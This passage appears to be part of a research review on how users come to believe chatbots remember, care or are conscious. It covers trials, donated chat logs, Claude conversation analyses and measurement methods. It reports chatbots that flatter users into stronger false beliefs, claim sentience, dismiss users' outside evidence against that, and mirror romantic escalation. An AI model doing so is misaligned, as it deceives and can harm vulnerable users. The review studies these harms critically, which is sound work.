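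In a companion study, 1,506 other people had one session with a friendly or cold version of the chatbot and answered the same questions about a month later. Friendliness made no significant difference to their belief that AI is really conscious. Kirk and colleagues infer that changing this belief takes repeated conversations. That may be right, but the two studies also differed in timing. The four-week participants answered soon after their last conversation, while the others had gone a month without the chatbot. One friendly conversation could have the same effect, but only briefly. If so, the four-week effect might also fade once people stopped using the chatbot.

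### Sudden turning points

Averages can hide sudden changes, because one user's fall in ratings cancels out another's rise. Sumida and colleagues therefore looked for large changes between one session and the next. In their study, 24 students talked to InteLLA, a GPT-4o-mini voice agent with an animated figure. They called a change in a rating a "crash" if it was more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the changes spread) below the average change, and a "surge" if it was more than one above. Across 202 pairs of consecutive sessions, perceived memory crashed 24 times and surged 29 times.

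These counts are weaker evidence of turning points than they appear, because the definition almost guarantees that some will be found. When changes follow a bell curve, about 16% lie beyond one standard deviation on each side, even if they all come from poor sleep or careless clicking. For perceived memory, 12% were crashes and 14% were surges. Whether the changes lasted is more informative. The rating returned to its earlier level after 16 of the 24 crashes, which suggests that most were bad days. But 20 of the 29 surges lasted, and some of those students may really have come to feel better remembered.

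The researchers also tried to detect these events with a program that analyzed what the students said, how they sounded and how they moved on camera. It did hardly better than chance for crashes in perceived memory, and somewhat better for surges.

The most convincing turning point comes from an interview with one student. After InteLLA failed to recall the name of the student's cat and repeated earlier questions, the student began "treating it more as speaking practice" and stopped trying to build a relationship. This change had a clear cause and affected how the student used the agent from then on. Another student said just being called by name made a session feel like a continuation of the day before. Sumida and colleagues cite a twelve-week study of 25 Replika users, whose relationships with the chatbot did not develop in a single direction either.

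A crash may be useful for people with mistaken beliefs, although Sumida and colleagues think designers should prevent crashes. The student with the cat ended up with a more accurate view of what the agent could remember. Similarly, a user who relies on a chatbot to remember an allergy would be much safer if the chatbot first forgot something harmless.

### What makes people feel remembered?

The students' average rating of InteLLA's memory stayed almost exactly level over the ten sessions, even though its store of past conversations grew every day and each session after the first opened with a reference to an earlier one.

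Students' earlier feelings did predict their ratings of perceived memory. When a student enjoyed a session more than usual, found the agent more familiar, or felt more comfortable opening up, perceived memory tended to be higher in the next session. Enjoyment was the strongest predictor. Perceived memory in turn predicted how comfortable the student would feel about personal topics in the following session. Sumida and colleagues conclude that feeling remembered is partly a judgement about the relationship, and that it encourages people to disclose more.

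This interpretation depends heavily on what the rating measures. It averages students' ratings of two statements, that the agent "remembers the content of our past conversations" and that it "understands me". The second is about mind attribution as much as memory. If a student raises her rating for "understands me" from 4 to 6 after a very enjoyable session but leaves "remembers" at 5, her perceived memory score rises from 4.5 to 5.5, although her opinion of the agent's memory hasn't changed. The familiarity score has a similar problem, because one of its two statements is that the agent "empathizes with my feelings". A link between familiarity and perceived memory could therefore partly come from measuring the same opinion twice. Publishing the results for the two memory statements separately would help to settle this.

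The student trial also had no comparison group using a chatbot without memory. It can show that students who felt more remembered opened up more later, but not that the memory feature caused the feeling or the openness. A student who was in a good mood all week, for example, might give higher ratings for everything.

The four-week trial provides better evidence that people can feel remembered for reasons other than memory. Kirk and colleagues asked participants whether the chatbot seemed to remember previous conversations. The average answer was 84 out of 100 among those whose chatbot had a memory feature and 33 among those whose chatbot had none, so people mostly noticed the difference. But among those without the feature, participants rated the friendly versions 13 points more personalised than the cold ones. Because the researchers assigned friendliness at random, this is good evidence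 that a warm manner can itself create an impression of being known.

### Why do the trials disagree about memory?

In the four-week trial, memory increased how conscious AI assistants seemed by 4.5 points out of 100 and how much the chatbot seemed like a friend by 3 points. It had no effect on how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot. In the five-day trial, memory didn't bring people closer to the chatbot, and the memory group ended up slightly less willing than the control group to say it is acceptable to seek advice or emotional support from AI.

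Some of this disagreement is only apparent. Akbulut and colleagues didn't ask about consciousness, so their trial can't contradict that result. They measured closeness on a scale of seven pictures, and the memory group averaged 0.03 higher than the control group, with a margin of error of about 0.25 either way. The four-week trial's 3-point effect on a 100-point scale corresponds to roughly 0.2 on the picture scale, which is within that margin. The five-day trial would therefore probably have missed an effect that small.

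The chatbots also differed in how visible they made their memory. Akbulut and colleagues instructed theirs to use its summary of past conversations subtly and never to state that it had one. InteLLA opened with something from an earlier session. When asked whether the chatbot seemed to know them and tailor its replies, the memory group in the five-day trial scored only 0.8 points higher than the control group on a seven-point scale. In the four-week trial, the difference was about half the scale. The questions weren't the same, but such a large gap suggests that many people in the five-day trial barely noticed the memory. Memory that people don't notice can still improve a chatbot's advice, but it is unlikely to convince them that the chatbot has a mind.

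The length of the trial may also matter. The chatbot had summaries of four conversations, all about relationships, by the last session of the five-day trial, but could have had about twenty by the end of the four-week trial.

On the first day, the memory group was less willing than the control group to act on the chatbot's advice, by about a third of a point on the seven-point scale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist advice from a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. This could explain a similar result in the survey group, but the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. As the researchers acknowledge, it did have long instructions about personalising its replies, which the control group's chatbot lacked. Any later difference between these groups could therefore come from the instructions, the memory or both. Giving the control group's chatbot the same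 instructions with an empty summary would have separated their effects.

The five-day and student trials agree better on disclosure. In the five-day trial, a language model counted the feelings, opinions, experiences and personal facts that participants mentioned. The count rose by about 0.16 per session in the control group and 0.25 in the memory group. This result was also exploratory, but it fits the finding that students who felt remembered were later more comfortable opening up. The memory group did not describe its conversations as more intimate than the control group did, so people may have been telling the chatbot more without realising it. If so, they would probably also underestimate how much it had stored about them.

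## What do the records of real users show about harm?

The controlled trials lasted four weeks at most, so they could easily miss harms that are rare or slow to develop. Chat logs and online posts can cover years of use outside research studies. They include some terrible cases, among them a user who died by suicide. But most of these records come from people who chose to share them, and they can't show how those people would have fared without a chatbot.

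### Reliance and what comes of it

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, separate how a person relies on a companion chatbot from any harm that results. Their Taxonomy of Relational Risks lists 14 behaviours that may indicate "emotional overreliance", which is reliance that becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to autonomy. A separate list has 35 harms, such as distress, dependency and divorce. A harm counts only if the conversation links it to the chatbot, so telling a chatbot about a sad event at work doesn't count.

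The researchers applied both lists to conversations donated by Character.AI and Replika users. After removing pure role-play, they had 114 conversations from 110 adults. The table shows how many contained each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What the user does | Conversations (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine companion | Treats the chatbot as a friend or partner, or credits it with feelings | 58 |
| Sharing private life | Tells it about personal matters, such as family or health | 35 |
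| Parasocial trust | Treats its advice on personal matters as credible | 22 |
| Emotional dependence | Relies on it for comfort or closeness | 16 |
| Emotional deference | Gives it authority over feelings or important personal judgements | 13 |
| Emotional contagion | Shows a mood that its replies have changed | 9 |
| Role-adherence distress | Gets upset when it departs from its expected character | 8 |
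| Distress after conflict | Reacts to a reply as a rejection or betrayal | 6 |
| Exclusivity claims | Says it understands or supports them as no person does | 5 |
| No need to talk to others | Says it reduces their need for human company | 5 |
| Feeling less alone | Says it fills a gap in their social life | 4 |
| Identity integration | Describes it as part of who they are | 3 |
| Attachment distress | Fears losing it or seeing it change | 2 |
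| Compulsive return | Keeps coming back despite trying to stop | 1 |

Four of these behaviours relate most directly to what users believe. "Genuine companion" includes attributing a mind to the chatbot, although affection alone is enough for the label. Exclusivity claims can express the belief that the chatbot understands the user. Parasocial trust and emotional deference concern whose judgement the user follows. One man repeatedly asked a chatbot called Psychologist how to interpret a girl's behaviour and whether he should keep contacting her. Another user, who may have been half joking, told her chatbot that she would hold it responsible if she broke up with her boyfriend and it went badly.

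One of the listed harms is losing confidence in one's own judgement, which the coders found in three messages, all from one conversation. They also found two messages, from two conversations, in which users had come to distrust their own memories. This is very little evidence that chatbots weaken people's confidence, though someone who is losing confidence may never write about it.

One woman's messages illustrate the false notions of responsibility that Akbulut and colleagues described. She told Alaric, her chatbot partner, that she felt guilty for not making more time for it, and she had also told it that it had helped keep her alive. As with Frank, the relationship seems to have both helped her and burdened her with a sense of duty to something that may have no use for her time.

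### Why these are not population rates

At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 72 conversations (63.2%), and at least one harm appeared in 12 conversations (10.5%). This does not show that one chatbot user in ten comes to harm.

These figures come from people who chose a companion app, agreed to answer a survey and then donated their chats. Of the 303 people surveyed, 167 agreed to donate, but some sent only screenshots, which the researchers excluded. People with embarrassing or painful conversations may have kept them private, or may have been keener to have them studied. Even if the sample were random, 12 cases out of 114 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 18%.

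The conversations also varied enormously in length, and a longer conversation is more likely to contain at least one of the behaviours. If each message had a 2% chance of showing one, a conversation of 10 messages would contain at least one about 18% of the time, and a conversation of 100 messages about 87% of the time. In the actual data, 9.8% of users' messages showed any of the behaviours, and five conversations contained 61% of those messages.

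The definitions are broad as well. Telling a chatbot that one's parents have been fighting counts as sharing private life. The harms include "negative emotions", and one user qualified partly because a conversation made her realise that she shouldn't have made fun of her boyfriend's interests, which seems good for him and perhaps for her. None of the harms requires a mistaken belief about the chatbot, so 10.5% isn't a rate of cognitive-level harm either.

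Nguyen and colleagues found that the behaviours often occurred together with harms, but the two lists overlap. They count "emotional dependence" as a behaviour and "dependency" as a harm, so a message such as "I need you to calm me down" could fit both. The connection between the two would then come partly from the definitions. The researchers say that the behaviours did not necessarily lead to harm and that their data can't establish causes.

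### Ordinary conversations

Sharma and colleagues avoided the problem of donated chats by sampling 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Some of the researchers work for Anthropic, which develops Claude. They used a language model to look for "disempowerment", which they define as holding inaccurate beliefs about reality, making value judgements that aren't authentically one's own, or acting against one's values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because they could rarely tell from a log what a user's values were or what the user did next.

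| What the model looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | About 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality | 0.076%, or about 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048%, or about 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action that went against their values | 0.018%, or about 1 in 5,600 |

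Relationships and lifestyle was the riskiest subject. About 8% of conversations about it had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, the most common subject. Marta's nightly talks about her marriage would count as relationship conversations.

The 10.5% and 0.048% figures could both be correct because the studies measured different things. The donated records came from companion apps and could include months of chats, and a single angry reaction to the chatbot could count as a harm. The Claude figures are for single conversations, most of them on practical subjects, which the model screened for evidence that a user had come to believe something false.

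Converting a rate per conversation into a rate per person also requires knowing how the cases are spread across users. Suppose everyone has 500 conversations a year and 0.048% of all conversations show a distorted belief. If these cases are spread randomly, about 21% of users will have at least one in a year. If each affected user has 50, just under 0.5% of users are affected. The logs of people who reported serious harm suggest that cases can be highly concentrated.

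Sharma and colleagues regard their rates of actual harm as a lower bound, since users may not recognise or report the harm. The rates probably do omit harms the model could not detect. But the model could also have classified a story or an exaggeration as a sincere belief, which would inflate the rates.

Signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were strongly attached to it. This fits the idea that beliefs about a chatbot make its influence more dangerous. However, the same model used the same text to rate both the user's attitude and the harm, so an emotional or dramatic conversation may have scored high on both.

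### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines severe cases, using 391,562 messages from 19 people, many of whom the researchers found through a support group for people harmed by chatbots. The chatbot's sentience was a major theme in about half the logs, and about half involved invented scientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light.

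A language model labelled the messages. The table gives the average share for each person's log.

| What the message contains | Chatbot's messages | User's messages |
|---|---|---|
| A claim or assumption that the chatbot has feelings or is conscious | 21.2% | 20.6% |
| Treatment of the chatbot as a person with moral status or rights | Not measured | 18.7% |
| Romantic interest | 9.1% | 5.8% |
| Support for a delusional belief | 29.4% | 15.5% |

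All 19 users wrote messages that treated the chatbot as sentient, and in 18 of the logs the chatbot claimed or implied that it was. These totals don't show how common such messages are elsewhere, because the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusions and counted treating the chatbot as sentient as one such sign.

The figure for the chatbots' claims is more reliable than the figure for the users' beliefs. People who checked a sample of the AI-generated labels agreed with 13 of the 14 that marked a chatbot as claiming feelings, but only 7 of the 12 that marked a user as treating the chatbot as sentient. About 81% of the chats with a known chatbot model used GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, so newer chatbots may claim feelings more or less often.

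The researchers also found that, in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same were 7.4 times the usual odds, and the odds that it would claim or imply sentience were 3.9 times the usual. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so if the usual chance were 25%, odds 7.4 times as high would mean a chance of about 71%.) After a user treated the chatbot as a person, the odds that it would claim sentience were 2.3 times the usual.

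The user's words probably influence the chatbot's to some extent, since the user's message is part of the model's input. But some of this pattern may arise because a romantic conversation has more romantic messages both before and after any given line, while the "usual" odds come from all the logs, including conversations in which nobody mentioned love or consciousness. A better test would compare the chatbot's messages just before and just after the user's remark within the same conversation.

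Conversations also tended to continue more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages at the same relative point. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely both to write romantic messages and to stay. The calculation didn't adjust for differences between users, so a few people who had long, romantic conversations could account for much of the gap.

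Individual logs can show how a belief develops, which averages can't. One participant started by using a chatbot to write fiction and ended up believing it was a sentient version of one of the characters. Another asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, then pasted it into one conversation after another. The chatbot described the result as "emergent behavior". A simpler explanation is that the user had built a memory feature by hand. Each new conversation began with text describing the same character, so the model continued in that character, and the user took this continuity as evidence of a lasting consciousness.

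### A loop of agreement

Dohnány and colleagues propose that chatbots and users can strengthen each other's false beliefs. They compare this to *folie à deux*, a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. They don't claim that the chatbot literally believes anything. Their proposed loop works roughly like this:

1. A user tells a chatbot something he suspects, for example that his colleagues are plotting against him.
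2. The reply supports the suspicion, because developers train chatbots partly on human ratings and people tend to rate agreement highly.
3. The support seems to come from a confident, objective and caring outsider, so the user becomes surer. He may also see more of a mind in the chatbot and grow closer to it.
4. He expresses the stronger belief in his next message. This becomes part of the model's input and makes further agreement more likely.
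5. As the cycle repeats, he may spend less time with people who would disagree.

To test the idea, they ran 300 ten-turn conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in each side's messages increased paranoia in the other's. This supports the fourth step, in which the user's words change the chatbot's output. It is poor evidence for the third, because a model playing a worried employee may simply be continuing a worried conversation.

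The logs support the second step well. In the Claude conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was flattering agreement with what the user already thought. Invented information was much rarer. In the logs of people who reported harm, chatbots also argued against corrections from outside the conversation. One user shared articles and the views of people they knew as evidence that the chatbot was not sentient, and the chatbot dismissed this evidence.

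The crucial third step is harder to confirm. Most of the Claude conversations that could distort beliefs escalated, with users adding new claims after each confirmation. A user who writes something more extreme may believe it more firmly, or may only now feel safe enough to say what he has believed for years. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues showed that approval from a chatbot made people surer they were right in a quarrel, but they didn't show that it could produce a delusion.

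When people let Claude make moral judgements or decisions for them, the conversations mostly stayed at the same level rather than escalating, with users returning for one verdict or instruction after another. The loop therefore seems to fit growing suspicions better than it fits handing over decisions, as Helen did with her pension.

Attachment and false belief may not be closely linked in the logs either, and a person can apparently develop one strongly without the other. After a user sent a romantic message, the odds that the user would make a delusional statement were only 0.4 times the usual odds. The researchers also noticed two groups among the 19 people: some made fantastic discoveries with a chatbot they treated as a friend or colleague, while others had a romance with it.

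Evidence for the fifth step is thin. Sixteen of the 19 people wrote at least five messages that the model labelled as expressing isolation. But such messages can't show whether the chatbot had drawn these users away from other people or they had turned to it because they were already alone.

### Grief when a companion changes

When a company changes a chatbot overnight, users' reactions can hint at what they thought they were talking to. In February 2023, Replika's owners abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data-protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which users reportedly found colder than the model it replaced. A study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues compared a total of 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each change, as described in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026).

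The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Of the posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health.

The companies chose the dates, so users' moods probably didn't cause the changes. This makes the study better evidence of cause and effect than most logs. But it counted posts, and unhappy people may post more. Suppose 1,000 users write one post each and 130 of the posts are negative. If the same 130 people then write four negative posts each while everyone else still writes one, the share of negative posts will rise from 13% to 37%, although no additional user has become unhappy. The expressions of grief suggest that more frequent posting doesn't fully explain the rise in negative posts, but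 we can't tell from that rise how many people were grieving.

De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, offer an explanation for users' feeling that a companion has become someone else. Earlier research found that people judge whether someone is still the same person more by morality and personality than by memory. A chatbot could therefore keep every stored fact about a user and still seem to have been replaced, even though perceived memory and the sense of a lasting someone may encourage each other.

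Whether users are mistaken to see a companion as someone who lasts depends on what they mean by the companion. If they mean a character with a certain manner, the update did end it, much as recasting an actor can end a role that viewers loved, and users can miss it without believing anything false. Some Replika users also experienced the change as a romantic rejection. After the update, the chatbot deflected their advances with lines such as "let's change the subject". Users who inferred that their companion no longer wanted them were wrong whether or not the chatbot had feelings, because a company had made the decision in response to a regulator.

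The woman who felt guilty about neglecting the chatbot Alaric made a similar inference. She remembered getting gifts and poems from it and concluded that it was no longer as invested in their relationship. The difference could have come from a software update, a change in the stored text or ordinary variation between replies.

In the most severe logs, the belief that a chatbot was conscious became dangerous. Several participants feared that a company would erase "their" chatbot, and this fear seemed to contribute to delusions about the developers. One man believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend and threatened to kill people who worked there.

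### Is heavy use an addiction?

Some people describe their heavy chatbot use as an addiction, although AI addiction is not yet a clinical diagnosis. Shen (2026), who studied why people become addicted to chatbots, acknowledges that critics see too little evidence of harmful consequences or impaired daily life to support the idea, but warns that real problems could go undiagnosed.

*Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, an article from Shen's university, UBC, describes 334 Reddit posts by people who said they were addicted or feared they might be. Some couldn't stop thinking about the chatbot, became anxious when they tried to quit, or reported damage to their work or studies. Because the researchers selected posts about addiction, the posts can show what people mean by the word, but not how many people have the problem or whether it differs from other compulsive habits.

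The donated conversations contained only one message about returning compulsively to the chatbot. This is weak evidence against addiction, because the coders could see only the chats, and somebody who struggles to stay away may complain to a friend or on a forum instead.

People can hold most mistaken beliefs about chatbots without using them heavily, so whether heavy use counts as an addiction has little bearing on those beliefs. Daniel missed his deadline after believing one promise, and a single cake could harm the man with the nut allergy.

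### What logs can show about causes

Heavy chatbot use may cause loneliness or result from it, and a third factor, such as a bereavement, could cause both. De Freitas and colleagues criticise earlier research on emotional dependence for not separating these explanations, and the same criticism applies to most of the logs.

Prior vulnerability plausibly explains at least part of the harm. In 15 of the 19 severe cases, the model flagged at least five messages in which users said they had, or believed they had, a specific mental disorder. The label is rough, as human checkers agreed with only 6 of 10 sampled cases. Some users may also have come to believe they had a disorder while talking to the chatbot. Dohnány and colleagues suggest that such users could be at greater risk because, for example, people with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs from little evidence and may therefore give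 too much weight to a chatbot's agreement.

The chatbot may still have contributed to the harm. If a man was already suspicious of his neighbours, his suspicion might not have grown if the chatbot had questioned his evidence. In that case, both his vulnerability and the chatbot's agreement were causes. But logs from people who came to harm can't show how often this happens. Researchers would also need logs from similar people who used chatbots as much and stayed well. If those people's chatbots claimed to have feelings just as often, such claims alone wouldn't explain why the 19 came to harm.

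Logs are most informative about causes when a user acts on something the chatbot wrote. Sharma and colleagues found users who sent Claude's drafts to partners or relatives and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The chatbot wrote the words that these users blamed for what followed. An angry person might have sent something worse without help, but a log that contains the draft, the decision to send it and the regret is much better evidence of cause than a lonely person's long chat history.

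## How can the development of these harms be measured?

A user who regrets sending a chatbot's draft may say so in the next message, but a belief that grows over months rarely shows up so clearly in one exchange. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, argue that researchers should measure how people change over time instead of only scoring single replies. They give the example of a user who mentions mental health problems ten times. Ten mentions in one conversation may reflect curiosity about the subject, while one mention in each of ten weekly conversations may point to a lasting problem. A test that ignores dates would treat the two cases alike. (Ten mentions in one night could also be a crisis, so the dates don't settle the matter by themselves.)

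Mitchell and colleagues call for measures of how people change, long-term data on the same people, and training methods that use both. They suggest treating a chatbot as an intervention and measuring its effects with tools from psychology. Using the measurements in training is the riskiest part of this plan, because a model trained to reduce the signs of a false belief might change how users write without changing what they believe.

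### Questionnaires, tasks and coded conversations

Researchers can ask people what they believe, watch what they do in a set task, or code their ordinary messages. The table shows how each method could apply to the four kinds of mistaken belief. The tasks for intention and memory are suggestions that still need testing.

| Belief about | Questionnaire | Task | Coded conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
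| Mind | Is it conscious? Does it have emotions? | Explain why a chatbot told a white lie | Messages that treat it as feeling or understanding |
| Intention | Does it have intentions or desires? | Choose whether to pay a few cents to see who sponsored a recommendation | Messages that assume it cares, promises or plots |
| Memory | What could it use in your next session? | Ask for a recipe a week after mentioning an allergy | References to earlier sessions without the missing text |
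| Reliability | How many of its answers in 100 will be right? | Accept or reject answers, some of them wrong | Messages that hand over a decision |
| *Main weakness* | People interpret the words differently | The situation is artificial | Many users never write down what they believe |

The Godspeed questionnaire, which comes from research on robots, is a common measure of anthropomorphism. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version in which people rate a chatbot from 1 to 5 on four scales: fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, and artificial to lifelike. If one user gives ratings of 5, 5, 1 and 4 and another gives 4, 4, 3 and 4, both average 3.75, but only the first firmly rejects the idea that the chatbot is conscious. Researchers tracking that belief should look at the third rating separately.

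*Connect With Me* used the full five-item version every week with people trying out Replika. The items' internal consistency was about 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, which means that people who rated one item highly tended to rate the others highly too. But their ratings could all have reflected how smoothly the chatbot talked.

*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) used more direct statements, such as "The agent has intentions" and "The agent has desires." These are the best available items on intention, but they don't cover what users think the intentions are. Nadia, who thinks her chatbot cares about her, and a man who thinks his is plotting against him could give the same answers.

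People also use rating scales differently, which makes their answers harder to compare. Miraglia, Peretti and colleagues (2023), in *Development and validation of the Attribution of Mental States Questionnaire (AMS-Q)*, offer a partial solution. Their participants rated how far a human being has each of 23 mental and sensory states, then did the same for a dog and a robot. The human rating serves as a baseline, so someone who rates "think" 5 for humans and 3 for a chatbot has the same gap between ratings as someone who rates it 4 and 2. But Miraglia and colleagues tested the questionnaire on Italian adults looking at silhouettes, so it still needs testing with people who have just used a chatbot.

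Other questionnaires measure a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025) used Godspeed alongside one of these, the Individual Differences in Anthropomorphism Questionnaire, with questions about the minds, emotions and intentions of various non-human things. Because the tendency may be stable, this questionnaire is better for predicting who will change than for detecting the change.

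A task can avoid asking about minds directly. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* showed people a cartoon in which a chatbot receives a gift it didn't want and replies that it likes it. Participants explained why the chatbot said this, and two raters noted whether each explanation included a thought, feeling or motive. This task is less likely than a questionnaire to put the idea of consciousness into people's heads, but the story assumes that the chatbot wanted something else, so a participant may just be explaining the story.

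### Scales that measure trust

According to *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023), the most widely used questionnaire for trust in automation is a checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. It contains statements of trust and of distrust, and researchers often reverse the distrust scores and add all the scores into one total. In *To Trust or Distrust AI*, Scharowski and Brühlmann (2024) tested the checklist with 1,485 people who watched trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems, and found that it measures trust and distrust as two separate things.

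Combining trust and distrust into a single score can therefore mislead researchers. On a seven-point scale, a user who both trusts and distrusts a chatbot strongly might score 6 on each. Reversing the distrust score gives 2, so her average is 4. A user with no strong feelings might score 2 on each and, after the same reversal, also average 4. If the first user's distrust fell to 2 over a month while her trust stayed the same, her average would rise to 6, and researchers would wrongly report that her trust had grown.

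In *Measuring and identifying factors of individuals' trust in Large Language Models*, De Duro, Veltri and colleagues (2025) used responses from 1,000 Americans to develop a scale of trust in language models. Its six statements measure closeness to the model and reliance on it. One statement is "Despite trusting LLMs' results overall, the last word is always mine." Agreeing with it should indicate limited reliance, but agreement correlated with greater reliance. The researchers suspect that people responded only to the opening words. They kept the statement in the scale, so a careful user who agrees with the whole statement gets a higher reliance score.

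None of these scales can show overtrust by itself, because they don't ask how often the chatbot is right.

Mitchell and colleagues also discuss having a model estimate people's questionnaire scores from their messages, so that users wouldn't have to answer the questions. They warn that such estimates are weak and depend on the context. For now, researchers should check the estimates against questionnaire scores from the same group of people.

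### A direct test of perceived memory

The student trial by Sumida and colleagues measured perceived memory partly by asking whether the agent "understands me". A better test would compare what users think a chatbot retains with what it actually retains. It could work as follows:

1. Researchers run the chatbot themselves, so that they can read everything it stores and everything that enters the model's input.
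2. Before a new session, they show the user 20 statements about her. Some are in the store, some are things she mentioned that the software didn't save, and some are plausible details she never mentioned.
3. For each statement, she answers whether the chatbot could use it in the next session.
4. The researchers count her mistakes in both directions.

Here is an invented result:

| | User thinks it is available | User thinks it isn't | Total |
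|---|---|---|---|
| In the store | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Not in the store | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 20 |

She overestimates the chatbot's memory for 4 of the 12 missing statements (33%) and underestimates it for 2 of the 8 stored ones (25%). A general question about how much the chatbot remembers would miss most of these errors, because she thinks it has 10 of the facts and it has 8, yet she is wrong about six of the 20 statements. Researchers should report both percentages, since someone who answers "yes" to everything would never underestimate the chatbot's memory.

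The researchers also need to compare the answers with what enters the model's input, since a retrieval system can leave out a fact it has stored. They could send the chatbot a typical request and record which facts the software selects.

Two more questions would cover the remaining mistakes. Asking "If you deleted yesterday's chat, could the chatbot still use this?" would test beliefs about deletion. Asking whether the chatbot has the user's exact words, a summary or the date would have revealed Priya's mistake about her migraine record.

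A task would show whether these beliefs affect what people do. Participants could use a chatbot to plan meals for an invented guest who can't eat nuts, then return a week later and ask it for a dessert. If the chatbot hasn't saved the allergy, leaving it out of the second request could endanger a real guest, but the task puts no one at risk. The researchers would then ask participants what the guest can't eat, to identify those who left out the allergy because they had forgotten it.

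People may learn how the chatbot's memory works from the test itself. Researchers could use new statements each time and give some participants the test only once, at the end. If those participants make more mistakes than people tested every week, the repeated testing has probably changed the weekly group's beliefs.

### Change per session

Once researchers have repeated measurements, a growth model can estimate how fast each person is changing:

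rating = starting level + slope × sessions since the first + error

Suppose Ana rates her agreement with "The chatbot cares about me" as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5 over five sessions. The best-fitting line starts at 2.0 and rises by 0.7 per session. Ben's ratings are 5, 5, 4, 5 and 4, so his line starts at 5.0 and falls by 0.2 per session. Their average slope is a rise of 0.25 per session, although Ana's ratings rose much faster than that and Ben's fell.

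Akbulut and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average slope and how much people differ from it. It also pulls each person's line towards the group's average, because a line through only five ratings is unreliable. Sumida and colleagues let students start at different levels but estimated one slope for everybody. That is reasonable with 24 people, but a single slope can't show whether some students are becoming more attached while others lose interest.

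A straight line can also miss change. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), the straight-line slope for anthropomorphism was almost zero (−0.02). A curve that fell and then rose fitted slightly better than the line by one statistical criterion and slightly worse by another. For perceived intelligence, the curve fitted better by both criteria. Researchers should plot the ratings and test for a curve before reporting that nothing changed.

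*Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI* (Picano and Niyato, 2026) models development as a series of distinct stages rather than a continuous change. In the first stage, the user treats the chatbot as a tool. In later stages, the user attributes thoughts and feelings to it, adapts to its apparent social role, becomes attached to it in daily life and finally lets it replace human relationships. The stage can't be observed directly, so the program calculates the probability of each one from cues in the user's messages and updates these probabilities after every turn.

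These stages fit a relationship that deepens, but not every harm in the classification. Helen signed her pension form while treating the chatbot as a tool, so she would still have been in the first stage. Picano and Niyato tested their planning method in simulation, and real users have not yet been shown to move through the stages.

### Does the belief come before the trust?

A cross-lagged model asks whether a belief at one session predicts trust at the next, after allowing for earlier trust:

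trust next time = person's usual level + a × belief now + b × trust now + error

If a is 0.2, a user whose belief is two points stronger than usual today should give a trust rating 0.4 points higher next time than if their belief were at its usual level, provided that today's trust is the same. Researchers usually fit a second equation with belief and trust swapped, because trusting a chatbot may also lead people to think that it cares.

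The "usual level" is essential. Suppose three users each rate their belief that a chatbot cares about them, then rate their trust in it at the next session, and do this twice.

| User | First belief → next trust | Second belief → next trust |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → 3 | 3 → 1 |
| B | 3 → 5 | 5 → 3 |
| C | 5 → 7 | 7 → 5 |

Across all six pairs, the correlation between belief and later trust is +0.45, because C usually gives higher ratings for both than A does. But within each user, later trust falls as belief rises, and subtracting each user's averages from their ratings leaves a perfect negative correlation. An analysis that mixed differences between users with changes within each user could wrongly conclude that stronger belief increases trust.

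The traditional cross-lagged model has no term for a person's usual level of trust and relies on an earlier trust rating to account for it. One rating measures someone's usual level imperfectly, so some of the difference between people remains unaccounted for. Hamaker, Kuiper and Grasman (2015), in *A critique of the cross-lagged panel model*, show that this can produce false effects or reverse the direction of real ones. *Why the Cross-Lagged Panel Model Is Almost Never the Right Choice* reports simulations in which the model was very likely to find false effects under realistic assumptions.

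Hamaker and colleagues' remedy, the random-intercept model, estimates a stable level for each person and analyses only the changes around that level. It needs at least three rounds of measurement, and *Problematic smartphone use and academic procrastination over an academic year* notes that it can be unstable in small samples with fewer than four rounds.

Sumida and colleagues had too few students to fit the full random-intercept model, but they did adjust for each student's usual level. When perceived memory was one point higher than usual, comfort with personal topics was 0.165 points higher at the next session. A second method of removing stable differences between students reduced this to 0.128, which was still statistically significant. The estimate for the opposite direction, from comfort to later perceived memory, fell from 0.268 to 0.197 and was no longer significant. It was still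 the larger of the two estimates, so the study is too small to show which influence is stronger, or that only one exists.

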